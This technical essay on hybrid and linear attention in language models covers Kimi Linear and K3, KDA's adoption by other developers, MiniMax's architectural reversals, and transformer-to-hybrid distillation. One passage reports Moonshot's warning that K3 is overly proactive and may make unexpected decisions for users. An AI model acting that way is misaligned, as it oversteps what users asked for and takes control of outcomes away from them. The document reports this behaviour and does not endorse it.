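After pretraining, the KDA hybrid beat full attention on 13 of the 14 tests and tied on the other. Most of the gaps were small, but it led by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.0 on one code test. The three models had the same data, size and training recipe, so the results also separate the benefit of KDA from that of a hybrid design in general. On long texts, the KDA hybrid did better than full attention, while the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did slightly worse.

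The results do not support the abstract's claim of a sizeable margin over full attention on every task. Full attention won two of the 12 tests after fine-tuning and three of the eight on long texts. One of those three was Frames, on which both hybrids scored lower. NVIDIA's 2024 hybrid had also trailed a transformer on questions that need two passages from a long text. The gap on Frames is under two points, so this may be a coincidence. But two developers with different recurrent layers found the difference independently, and architectural diversity would need recurring differences of this kind to work as a hedge.

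Moonshot gave the attention layers no explicit information about word order and relied on KDA to supply it. When Moonshot added RoPE, the usual method for encoding position, short-text results stayed similar but the long-text average fell from 54.5 to 51.8. The paper attributes the drop to RoPE making the attention layers too dependent on short-range order. Qwen had also tried leaving out position information and found that, after post-training, its model more often failed to stop writing. Moonshot has nevertheless left it out of the attention layers in K3.

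The team trained the KDA hybrid and the full-attention model further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using the same algorithm and settings for both. The two started at about the same accuracy on the training problems, but the hybrid improved faster and the gap kept widening. The hybrid also improved faster on two separate mathematics tests. *Kimi Linear* presents these results as curves, without final scores, and only for mathematics. They do show that a reinforcement learning method from Moonshot's transformers can work on a hybrid without special settings.

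The KDA hybrid and the full-attention model ran at similar speeds up to about 16,000 tokens. At one million tokens, the hybrid processed its input 2.9 times as fast and generated up to six times as much text in the same time. Only a quarter of its layers keep a cache, so it needs up to 75% less cache memory. Part of the sixfold gain comes from using the freed memory to process more texts at once.

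Cerruti and colleagues at ETH Zurich independently compared KDA with other designs at a much smaller scale, training models with 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. KDA had the lowest final prediction error of any design they tried when they trained it with Muon, a method of updating a model's weights that Moonshot also uses.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model of its size. K3 accepts a million tokens and can process images as well as text.

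Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, 69 with KDA and 24 with attention. Every fourth layer is an attention layer, and so is the last, which puts the ratio of KDA to attention layers slightly below 3:1. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer notes that K3 uses a modified version of KDA. The basic design is the same, with a state of 128 by 128 numbers in each head.

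SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page by a research firm that tracks AI hardware, and a related SemiAnalysis page give enough detail to estimate the memory. Each KDA layer has 96 heads, so the 69 layers together hold 69 × 96 × 128 × 128, or about 109 million numbers, however long the text is. The attention layers compress each token to 512 numbers, which adds 24 × 512 = 12,288 numbers per token to the cache. The cache therefore outgrows the KDA states after about 8,800 tokens. At two bytes per number, a text of 1,048,576 tokens needs a 24 GB cache, compared with 93 GB if every layer used the same attention. (MLA may store a few more numbers per token, which would raise both figures slightly.)

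The KDA states are small, but they complicate the common practice of saving money by reusing earlier computation. A programming assistant sends the model the same long conversation again and again, with a little new text at the end. With attention, a server can keep the old cache and reuse it up to the point where the text changes. A recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes memory management for the attention cache and the recurrent state as one of many changes its software needed, which LMSYS developed with Moonshot and NVIDIA.

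Moonshot wrote a similar reuse method for vLLM. The company reports that over 90% of the input in programming work can reuse saved results, and it charges $0.30 per million tokens for such input instead of $3.00. A developer who adopts KDA without this software would lose much of the saving.

### What explains the efficiency gain

Moonshot AI claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. If this means the computation needed to reach a given quality, K2's design would need 2.5 times as much as K3's. But the company attributes the gain to several changes together:

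- KDA in most of the layers
- Attention Residuals, a new way of combining the outputs of earlier layers
- a sparser mixture of experts, which uses 16 of 896 experts for each token
- better training methods and data

Attention Residuals replaces the usual running total of layer outputs with an average weighted by a softmax. K3 uses less softmax attention between tokens than K2 but adds this softmax between layers.

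According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot credits Attention Residuals alone with about 25% higher training efficiency. If the gains multiply, the other changes together account for a factor of 2.5 / 1.25 = 2, of which KDA's share is unknown. The Kimi Linear experiments measured KDA's effect separately by comparing it with full attention under an identical recipe, but on much smaller models. To find KDA's share in K3, Moonshot would need to train a large model that differs only in the mixer, which would be very expensive.

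### K3 against closed models

In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot states that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance but consistently beat the other open and closed models in the tests, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because Moonshot ran different models in different agent programs, and on one programming benchmark, Fable 5 fell back to other behaviour in 35% of tasks, which may have lowered its score.

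Even so, K3 is good evidence that a model can use recurrent layers for three-quarters of its sequence mixing and come close to the best closed models. But the closed models may be hybrids too, so we can't use K3 to compare hybrids with transformers at this level of performance.

Moonshot also warns that K3 is too proactive and may make unexpected decisions for users when their intent is unclear or a minor problem arises. The company attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and advises users to set explicit limits in their instructions. A transformer trained the same way could well develop the same behaviour, so replacing KDA with attention would probably not fix it.

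### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched an upgraded model, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and promised its weights by 4 November. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which carries a company statement, credits the upgrade to much more computation in post-training and to improvements in reinforcement learning and the handling of long texts. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On one of Moonshot's own programming tests, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 about 56%.

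The new model reportedly keeps the KDA layers and uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24, although the company statement does not mention this. Such a change would follow a suggestion in *Kimi Linear*, which argues that the two methods have complementary weaknesses, since sparse attention needs a full cache and linear attention retrieves less precisely. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August, had already combined a recurrent layer with sparse attention.

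If the report is right, Moonshot now relies on a direct competitor's method for part of its long-text processing. DeepSeek's indexer picks individual tokens, while Qwen's picks blocks of four tokens.

### KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash

GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai, another Chinese competitor of Moonshot, has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 34 KDA layers and 11 layers that combine MLA with DeepSeek's sparse attention. gmagazine, a little-known website, takes the same counts from the released configuration file but describes the 11 layers as full attention.

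GLM-5.3-Flash has 45 layers. According to Raschka, about three-quarters of them are Moonshot's recurrent layers, and the rest use DeepSeek's attention methods. The model also carries information between layers along four parallel paths, in the style of DeepSeek V4. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four paths. Z.ai took the mixture of experts from its own previous model, GLM-5.2, and scaled it down.

### Yandex's test of KDA

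The Russian company Yandex describes its borrowing in more detail. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, three billion of them active. It has 36 KDA layers, 12 full-attention layers and 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. These numbers match those of Qwen3-Next, whose architecture Yandex used as its starting point. Yandex replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA, added Moonshot's Attention Residuals, and used DeepSeek-V3's method of spreading tokens evenly among the experts.

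Yandex tested switching the recurrent layer to KDA in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The switch lowered prediction error by about 0.02 and raised scores by 2 to 6 points in mathematics, 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and 2 to 4 points on educational tasks and information extraction. Attention Residuals brought gains of similar size. The results matter because Yandex invented neither method and had less reason than Moonshot to favour them.

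In a second experiment, Yandex trained four larger versions from scratch on two trillion tokens each and added one group of changes at a time.

| Version | Average score | Gain over previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next architecture, older data | 63.0 | |
| New data | 67.0 | 3.9 |
| New data and architecture | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| New data, architecture and training settings | 69.1 | 0.5 |

The new data contributed more than twice as much as the new architecture, which included KDA and Attention Residuals. The architectural changes helped most with programming and reasoning. The mathematics average fell slightly, from 72.8 to 72.1, even though KDA had improved mathematics in the smaller models. Gains from a new layer in small trials may therefore shrink or disappear once a developer combines it with other changes.

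### Expert layers and other shared parts

K3 also appears to share LatentMoE, the modified mixture of experts, with NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3 models. Moonshot calls its version Stable LatentMoE. According to SemiAnalysis, most of K3's experts work on compressed vectors with 3,584 numbers, half the model's usual 7,168, and the layer expands their combined output at the end. This cuts the weights each expert needs by about half, so a developer can fit in more experts. The name strongly suggests that Moonshot built on NVIDIA's design, but Moonshot does not credit a source in its announcement.

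The table lists the main shared parts.

| Part | Developer associated with it | Also in |
|---|---|---|
| KDA | Moonshot | GLM-5.3-Flash, AliceAI, Super Apriel |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot | AliceAI |
| MLA | DeepSeek | Kimi Linear, K3, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Sparse attention with a token indexer | DeepSeek | GLM-5.3-Flash, reportedly K3.1 Pro |
| Balancing method for experts | DeepSeek | AliceAI |
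| LatentMoE | NVIDIA | K3, under a similar name |

Open publication makes this exchange easier. Moonshot released KDA's code for training and for vLLM along with Kimi Linear, so a competitor could test the layer without writing its own implementation. Competitors get a better layer, and Moonshot benefits too because these new users find faults and improve the shared software. As a result, the models become more alike, even though no company set out to copy a whole system.

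### Variety within a model and between models

K3 uses two kinds of sequence mixer, KDA and softmax attention, while a transformer such as Kimi K2 uses one. GLM-5.3-Flash and AliceAI also use both, and KDA makes up 74% of the layers in K3, 76% in GLM-5.3-Flash and 75% in AliceAI. Each model is more varied internally than a transformer, but diversity works as a hedge only if models differ from one another, and these three differ little in their mix of layers.

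Suppose, for example, that softmax attention and KDA each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, that these chances are independent, and that a model fails if either kind of layer in it is flawed.

| Pair of models | First fails | Second fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer and a pure KDA model | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| A transformer and a KDA hybrid | 1% | 1.99% | 1% |
| Two KDA hybrids | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

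Under these assumptions, the hybrid gives no protection against a flaw in softmax attention, because it fails whenever the transformer does, and it also has a second way to fail. Two hybrids from different companies always fail together, so they are a worse pair than two transformers, which would both fail only 1% of the time.

The result reverses if each kind of layer can take over when the other is flawed, because a hybrid would then fail only if both flaws were present, with a probability of 0.01%. How the layers divide the work determines which case is closer to the truth. In the small hybrids that Qiao and colleagues tested, recurrent layers could not replace attention for retrieving distant facts, but they may be a better substitute for it on short texts.

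The calculation covers only flaws in a layer's design. Two models that use the same equations can still learn different things, because each developer chooses its own data and trains its own weights. Yandex made its previous large model by further training the weights of Qwen3-235B. AliceAI borrows more of its architecture from Qwen and Moonshot, but Yandex trained it from random weights on a new corpus with a lot of Russian text. It may therefore share fewer learned errors with Qwen than its predecessor did.

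## MiniMax: linear attention adopted, dropped and replaced

Days before Moonshot published Kimi Linear in October 2025, another Chinese company, MiniMax, explained why it had given up linear attention. In its earlier models, seven of every eight layers used a recurrent design called Lightning Attention. Its new model, M2, used full attention throughout, and the next one, M3, switched to sparse attention. The table combines figures from MiniMax's papers with those for M3 in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

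| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Sequence mixers | Longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456B (45.9B) | 70 Lightning, 10 full attention | 1M tokens in training, 4M in use |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 456B (45.9B) | 70 Lightning, 10 full attention | 1M |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 229.9B (9.8B) | 62 full attention | 192K |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 428B (23B) | 57 sparse attention, 3 full attention | 1M |

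### A fixed rate of forgetting

Lightning Attention is linear attention with a decay. In the notation of Qiao and colleagues, its state follows

S_t = γ S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

In Lightning Attention, each head multiplies its state by a fixed decay γ, between 0 and 1, at every token. After 1,000 tokens, a head with γ = 0.99 retains about 0.004% of an entry and a head with γ = 0.999 retains 37%, whether the entry holds a filler word or an account number. Heads with different decays can cover different distances, but none can retain an important item for longer or clear its state when the subject changes. Mamba-2 updates its state with the same formula but computes a new decay from each token.

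A fixed decay is easy to compute because how much an entry has shrunk depends only on its distance. MiniMax computes the layer in blocks, much as Mamba-2 does. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the company's paper on its first hybrid, reports that training speed stayed constant as texts grew longer. Lightning was the only linear design tested that ran faster than an optimised version of softmax attention.

### The scale of the bet

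In late 2023 Zhong Yiran, who had worked on linear attention since 2021, was looking for a company that would try it in a very large model. According to 李, Zhong's biggest experiment so far had 15 billion parameters. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, agreed to take on the project, which would use more than 80% of the company's research and development resources. Zhong later recalled that he had put the chance of success at close to 99%, but guessed that Yan saw it as about even.

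The team first hoped to do without full attention. A pure linear model with about 15 billion parameters performed almost as well as a transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts. MiniMax therefore put full attention back into every eighth layer, which Zhong called a fallback. The company ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before it began training the final model in mid-2024, on a cluster that varied between 1,500 and 2,500 NVIDIA H800 chips. It also rewrote its training and serving software because existing programs were built mainly for softmax attention.

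MiniMax chose the model's size so that one machine with eight chips and 640 GB of memory could process a million tokens. The weights take about 456 GB at one byte each. The ten full-attention layers each have eight key-value heads of size 128, so at two bytes per number they add 2 × 10 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 40,960 bytes per token to the KV cache. A text of 1,048,576 tokens therefore needs 40 GB of cache. With full attention in all 80 layers, it would need 320 GB, which would not fit in memory alongside the weights.

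*MiniMax-01* calls this the first successful large-scale use of linear attention. That is true only if Mamba layers don't count as linear attention, since AI21 had released a Mamba hybrid with 398 billion parameters five months earlier.

### What the early tests showed

MiniMax had good evidence for its design. It trained pure softmax, pure Lightning and hybrid models at six sizes from 70 million to seven billion parameters. Pure Lightning did about as well as softmax on most tests but was poor at finding a planted fact, while the hybrid beat both at that task. The company also built hybrids with sliding windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens in place of Lightning. At three billion parameters, the Lightning hybrid scored 98.0 on finding planted facts, compared with 57.9 for the best sliding-window model.

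In a larger matched comparison, with 28 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, the Lightning hybrid beat softmax attention on six of eight tests. It led by four points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 0.2 points on MMLU.

The paper's explanation for the good retrieval is weak. It is that Lightning Attention has a larger state than softmax attention when softmax attention is rewritten as a recurrence. But that recurrence rereads the whole cache for every new token, so the size of its running state does not limit what it can retrieve. Pure Lightning also has the larger state, yet it was the worst of the three at retrieval.

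One result hinted at trouble with scale. MiniMax fitted curves for prediction error L as a function of the computing budget C:

- softmax attention: L = 3.7087 C^(−0.0798)
- Lightning hybrid: L = 3.4797 C^(−0.0763)

The hybrid starts with lower prediction error but improves more slowly. Dividing one formula by the other shows that each tenfold increase in computation reduces its relative advantage by about 0.8 percentage points. Such a small difference in exponents could be a fitting error, and prediction error is a poor measure of reasoning ability. Still, the curves gave no reason to expect the hybrid's lead to last indefinitely.

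### M1 and the precision problem

In June 2025 MiniMax turned the hybrid into a reasoning model, M1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it and then applied reinforcement learning. Recurrent layers are useful during reinforcement learning because the model has to write many long answers. M1 needs about a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a transformer, to write an answer of 100,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 chips, which would have cost about $535,000 to rent.

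M1's rewards did not rise at first during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, serving software generates the answers, and training software then recalculates the probability of each token to decide how to adjust the weights. Both programs should compute the same probabilities, but the correlation between them was only about 0.9. Engineers checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output head, which turns the model's final vectors into token probabilities. When they switched the output head to 32-bit numbers, the correlation rose to about 0.99 and the model began to learn.

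MiniMax had not seen this mismatch in smaller softmax models without mixtures of experts. M1 was larger and used mixtures of experts as well as Lightning Attention, so the comparison does not show that Lightning Attention caused the mismatch.

Another difficulty was more closely linked to the new layer. When the team lengthened the training texts too quickly, the gradients, which are used to adjust the weights, suddenly became enormous. *MiniMax-M1* attributes this to Lightning's decay rates, which differ between layers and make the early ones concentrate on nearby text, so that they could not adapt as fast as the later ones. MiniMax reduced the problem by lengthening the texts in four stages, from 32,000 tokens to one million.

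The hybrid also exposed a weakness in a common training method, which ignores some updates when a token's probability changes too much. The method was discarding many updates for words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, and this hurt the hybrid particularly badly. MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, keeps these updates but limits their weight. CISPO also helped an ordinary transformer, a Qwen model, on which it matched a rival method in half the training steps.

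M1's published scores showed little sign of a general weakness on long texts. On a test of telling apart similar items in 128,000 tokens, it scored 73.4, compared with 51.5 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. M1 scored lower on competition mathematics (76.9 against 87.5), but the two models were trained differently, so the mixer may not have caused the gap.

### Why M2 returned to full attention

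Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the tests in common use when MiniMax developed Text-01. At a larger scale, it showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on several connected steps. For example, a question may ask where a film's director was born when one document names the director and another gives the director's birthplace.

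The team then designed small tests of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But nobody knew whether success on these tests would carry over to a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other, undetected weaknesses. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the later technical paper, repeats this argument and adds that different architectures respond unpredictably to changes in data and training recipe.

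Detecting such losses takes many test questions. Suppose two models each answer about half of a test's questions correctly, and a developer wants to detect a difference of two percentage points. If each model gets n separate questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 / n), so each model needs 5,000 questions to bring it down to one point, half the difference. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, but 5,000 agent tasks that each take an hour would still be a large experiment, and it would cover only one kind of ability.

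Sun also lists three engineering problems:

- **Low precision.** A recurrent layer computes each state from the one before, so rounding errors can build up. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a running sum that grows by 1 at each step gets stuck at 256, because the next number the format can represent is 258. An attention layer writes each key and value to its cache once and leaves it there.
- **Prefix caching.** Servers cannot easily reuse earlier computation when a layer keeps overwriting its state, a problem that Moonshot has since addressed for KDA.
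- **Speculative decoding.** A small module drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects a draft, the server can delete the extra entries from a KV cache, but it needs an earlier copy of a recurrent state.

He thought all three were solvable, and described linear attention as having some way to go rather than as a dead end.

Sun gives no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so the main claim is hard to check. It has some outside support, since hybrids from NVIDIA and Moonshot also trailed full attention on questions that combine several passages or documents, though neither used MiniMax's type of recurrent layer.

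### The sliding-window experiments

The numbers MiniMax did publish are for sliding-window attention, another way of saving computation. The M2 team replaced some of a model's full attention with sliding windows and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried different proportions of the two, varied the settings for word positions, and mixed the two types of attention both within and between layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares one of these versions with the original model. The last four rows of the table show results after fine-tuning.

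| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Several planted facts, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Several planted facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt, into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
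| Translation learned from the prompt, from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| *After fine-tuning:* | | |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a shop | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service for a telephone company | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The windows did not noticeably lower the model's scores on MMLU and MATH, but the model did worse when it had to use a long text or learn a task from its prompt. This is good evidence that standard tests can miss a serious defect in a changed architecture.

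The M2 experiments with sliding-window attention are poor evidence against Lightning Attention. MiniMax's own small models had already shown that Lightning hybrids were far better than sliding-window hybrids at finding planted facts. The M2 experiments also started from a trained transformer. Sun explains that the attention heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and later training could hardly move them. If a layer containing such a head is converted to a sliding window, the head loses access to most of the text. A model trained with sliding windows from the start can develop its retrieval heads in the layers with full attention.

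### M3 and the cost of long tasks

Full attention needed a lot of computation for M2's target users. An agent that writes software accumulates search results, program output and error messages over many turns. M2 also keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, because deleting it hurts performance. If an agent takes 50 turns and each adds 4,000 tokens, the text reaches 200,000 tokens, and attention requires about 20 billion comparisons in total, even if the server never repeats any work. Fifty separate texts of 4,000 tokens would need only 0.4 billion.

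MiniMax released M3's weights on 12 June 2026, according to Modular's *Day Zero* (2026). The company had again dropped full attention, after eight months of using it, but did not return to a recurrent layer. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Sun co-authored, describes the replacement.

MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) adds a small indexer, which scores every earlier token separately for each group of heads that share keys and values. It then divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, rates each block by its highest-scoring token and selects 16 blocks. One of them is always the block that contains the current token. The group applies softmax attention to these 2,048 tokens and ignores the rest. (In Qwen's version, all heads share one selection.)

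Choosing the top 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training signal cannot improve the indexer. MiniMax instead trains the indexer to imitate the main attention's weights. During warm-up, the main attention covers the full text. Afterwards, the comparison includes only the blocks the indexer has selected, so this training does not correct the indexer when it misses a useful block.

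Lai and colleagues give formulas for the computation over a text of N tokens:

- full attention: 2 × H × d × N²
- MSA: G × d_i × N² + 4 × H × d × N × 2,048

H is the number of query heads, G the number of groups, d the size of a head and d_i the size of the indexer's vectors. The paper's test model has H = 64, G = 4 and d = 128. If d_i is also 128, full attention needs 16,384 N² operations and the indexer needs 512 N². At 1,048,576 tokens, MSA cuts total operations by a factor of 28.4, which matches the paper's figure. The indexer's scan accounts for about 89% of the remaining operations. MSA's operations therefore still grow quadratically with text length, and it can never cut them by more than a factor of 16,384 / 512 = 32. It also keeps the entire KV cache, which Lightning Attention had removed from seven-eighths of the layers.

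The actual speedup is smaller, since selecting and collecting blocks takes time. On H800 chips at one million tokens, Lai and colleagues measured MSA as 14.2 times as fast as full attention when reading input and 7.6 times as fast when generating. Before the launch, VentureBeat had reported MiniMax's claims of 9.7 and 15.6 times, but MiniMax was comparing M3 with M2, whereas the paper compares two kinds of attention with the same heads.

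### Does M3 meet the standard that ruled out the hybrid?

MiniMax tested MSA in three models with 109 billion parameters and a training budget of three trillion tokens. One used full attention, one used MSA from the start, and one switched from full attention to MSA for the last 400 billion tokens. The model that used MSA from the start beat the full-attention model on 24 of 30 tests. The converted model beat it on 14, lost on 15 and tied on one. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. It was 2.1 points behind on a group of document search and ranking tasks, and the paper reports a remaining gap in long-text retrieval.

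This is more evidence than MiniMax published for its Lightning hybrid, but of the same kind. For agent tasks, Lai and colleagues report how well the models predict the text, not how often they complete the task. The test models are also about a quarter of M3's size, and by Sun's October 2025 argument, performance losses could still appear in the larger model.

By then, as 李 explains, long agent tasks had increased the computation that full attention required. Sparse attention had come to seem less risky than a recurrent layer. A sparse layer can still read any earlier token exactly if the indexer selects it. Lai and colleagues also chose softmax attention to reuse existing software and hardware. When M3 was released, vLLM could already run it with prefix caching and speculative decoding.

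### Later evidence on hybrids

Scholak (2025) replied to Sun's post within days, in *Trouble in LA LA Land*. His team was building hybrids, and he read MiniMax's verdict as being about production readiness. He agreed with much of it, because he had lost time to software for recurrent layers that would not compile or lacked prefix caching. He thought full attention was the right choice at the time for a large model with millions of users.

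But Scholak argued that M2's design would bring the problem back. A model that reasons once and then answers can work in short sections and delete the old ones, so full attention takes little compute. M2 cannot do this because its later turns depend on its earlier reasoning. Scholak expected hybrids to be the better choice for such work, with a search procedure choosing which layers keep full attention. M3 bore out his point about compute, although MiniMax chose a different solution.

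The day after his post, Moonshot reported that its 3:1 hybrid had beaten full attention. Scholak welcomed the result but noted that M2 was about five times as large as Moonshot's model. The later Kimi K3 is far larger than M2, but there is no full-attention version to compare it with, so it could still have a hidden loss of the kind MiniMax described.

Qiao and colleagues tested what the more efficient layers contribute to hybrid models. They trained a transformer and six hybrids, three with sliding windows of different sizes and one each with Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. All had nearly the same prediction error on ordinary text. Their performance on long texts differed widely early in training, but with enough data the hybrids ended up close to one another and to full attention. The more efficient layers mainly affected how soon the full-attention layers learned to retrieve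 facts from far back in the text.

Sliding-window hybrids with windows of 2,048 tokens learned long-range retrieval more slowly than those with windows of 128. A large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next word, so the full-attention layers get less training in retrieving information from further back. Qiao and colleagues then removed explicit position information from the full-attention layers of a small-window hybrid with 0.66 billion parameters. Its RULER score at 16,000 tokens rose from 46.1 to 52.9, compared with 47.2 for the transformer. So MiniMax might have gained more from improving its ten full-attention layers than from replacing Lightning with a better recurrent layer.

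These findings make a permanent deficit in hybrids less likely, but they do not rule one out. The models were small and had one recurrent layer for each attention layer, while MiniMax's had seven for each. The main comparison measured prediction error on long reports and retrieval of planted facts, neither of which tests multi-hop reasoning. The ratio could plausibly matter because a model that must find the director before it can look up the birthplace needs the second lookup to happen in a later layer than the first. A hybrid with full attention in ten of its 80 layers has fewer opportunities to do this than a transformer.

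### A reversible choice

MiniMax had committed most of its research to Lightning Attention, built its own software for it and trained two large models with it, yet dropped it within a year. Modularity makes a recurrent layer easy to remove as well as to adopt, so MiniMax could keep much of the rest of its design. Text-01 and M2 both use mixtures of experts, the same way of encoding positions, and attention heads that share keys and values.

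When MiniMax lost confidence in its hybrid, it returned to the design that it and its competitors understood best. This is a reasonable way to manage risk in one product, but it undermines architectural diversity as a hedge against shared failures. That hedge requires models that fail differently, and by MiniMax's account its hybrid did fail differently from a transformer. The company saw this as a reason to drop it, especially as nobody could say what other differences might turn up. If many developers reason this way, they will tend to return to similar designs just when an unusual one starts to behave differently.

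Developers can still adopt techniques that another developer has dropped. 李 reports that MiniCPM-SALA, a model released in February 2026, combines Lightning Attention with sparse attention. MiniMax had dropped Lightning Attention four months earlier and would adopt sparse attention four months later.

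## Turning trained transformers into hybrids

MiniMax trained its hybrids from scratch, which took most of its research budget. A developer that already has a good transformer can instead convert it by replacing some or all of its attention layers with recurrent ones and training the result a little further. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the converted model the student. Conversion is cheap, but the student inherits most of what the teacher learned, possibly including its faults.

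### Why attention weights fit a recurrent layer

An attention layer has four tables of learned numbers. Three produce queries, keys and values, and the fourth turns the layer's result back into a vector for the rest of the network. A linear-attention layer has the same four tables but combines the queries, keys and values differently, so a developer can copy the tables and change only that calculation.

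The copied layer gives different output because it lacks the softmax. Suppose three tokens score 4, 2 and 0 against the current query. Softmax attention gives them weights of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Linear attention that divides each score by the total gives them 66.7%, 33.3% and 0%. The order is the same, but the best match stands out much less. Copied weights are therefore a good starting point for training but don't make a working model by themselves.

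Researchers have converted transformers to linear attention since at least 2021. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) converted large chat models using Mamba layers. They used the key weights for Mamba's B, the query weights for C and the value weights for the input. Mamba's step size and matrix A have no counterpart in attention, so the student model has to learn them from scratch.

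To test whether the copied weights help, Wang and colleagues twice trained a hybrid with equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers. It scored 48.0 on MMLU when its Mamba layers started from attention weights, but about the level of guessing (26.2) when they started from random weights.

### The steps of a conversion

Recipes vary, but a typical one has four steps:

1. Copy the feed-forward layers and everything else outside the sequence mixers.
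2. Replace the chosen attention layers with recurrent layers, which start from the attention weights.
3. Train only the recurrent layers, until each one closely reproduces the output of the attention layer it replaced.
4. Train the whole model to predict the next token with the same probabilities as the teacher.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, use 100 million tokens for the third step and 600 million for the fourth. In the fourth step, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

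D = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the teacher's probability for token y and q(y) is the student's. D is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher, including wrong tokens. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to the wrong year for some event and 40% to the right one. A student with the same split has a loss of zero. One that gives 90% to the right year has a loss of about 0.75, so training pushes it towards the teacher's mistake.

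Wang and colleagues skipped the third step. They assumed that most of a transformer's knowledge is in its feed-forward layers, so they first trained the Mamba layers with the feed-forward layers frozen. In a short trial with no attention left, freezing these layers gave a perplexity of 3.36, compared with 66.7 when all the weights were trained. They unfroze everything in later stages.

### How much attention has to stay

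Wang and colleagues converted Llama-3 8B Instruct using about 20 billion tokens, in less than five days on eight GPUs. The table gives their Mamba-2 student models' scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Layer ratio | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7.32 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| 3:1 | 6.74 | 53.9 | 38.1 |
| 7:1 | 6.48 | 50.9 | 35.0 |
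| No attention | 5.64 | 44.2 | not reported |

The teacher scored 8.00 on MT-Bench, so the abstract's claim that a student with a quarter of the attention layers performs comparably is generous. Removing attention layers also hurt mathematics scores much more than knowledge scores. On AlpacaEval, another chat test, a 1:1 student with the original Mamba beat the teacher by 29.6 to 22.9, but the student's extra preference training may explain its lead.

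Researchers at Apple removed attention completely. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, converted the transformer Pythia-1B in two stages. They first spent one billion tokens on a linear-attention version with a learned function φ, which makes its weights more like those of softmax. They then added Mamba-2's decay and other parts, set so that they had no effect at first, and trained for another nine billion tokens. The student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86. Direct conversion to Mamba, without the intermediate version, gave a perplexity above 100. (These results come from a corrected version of the paper, because a programming error had kept the decay from training properly in the first.)

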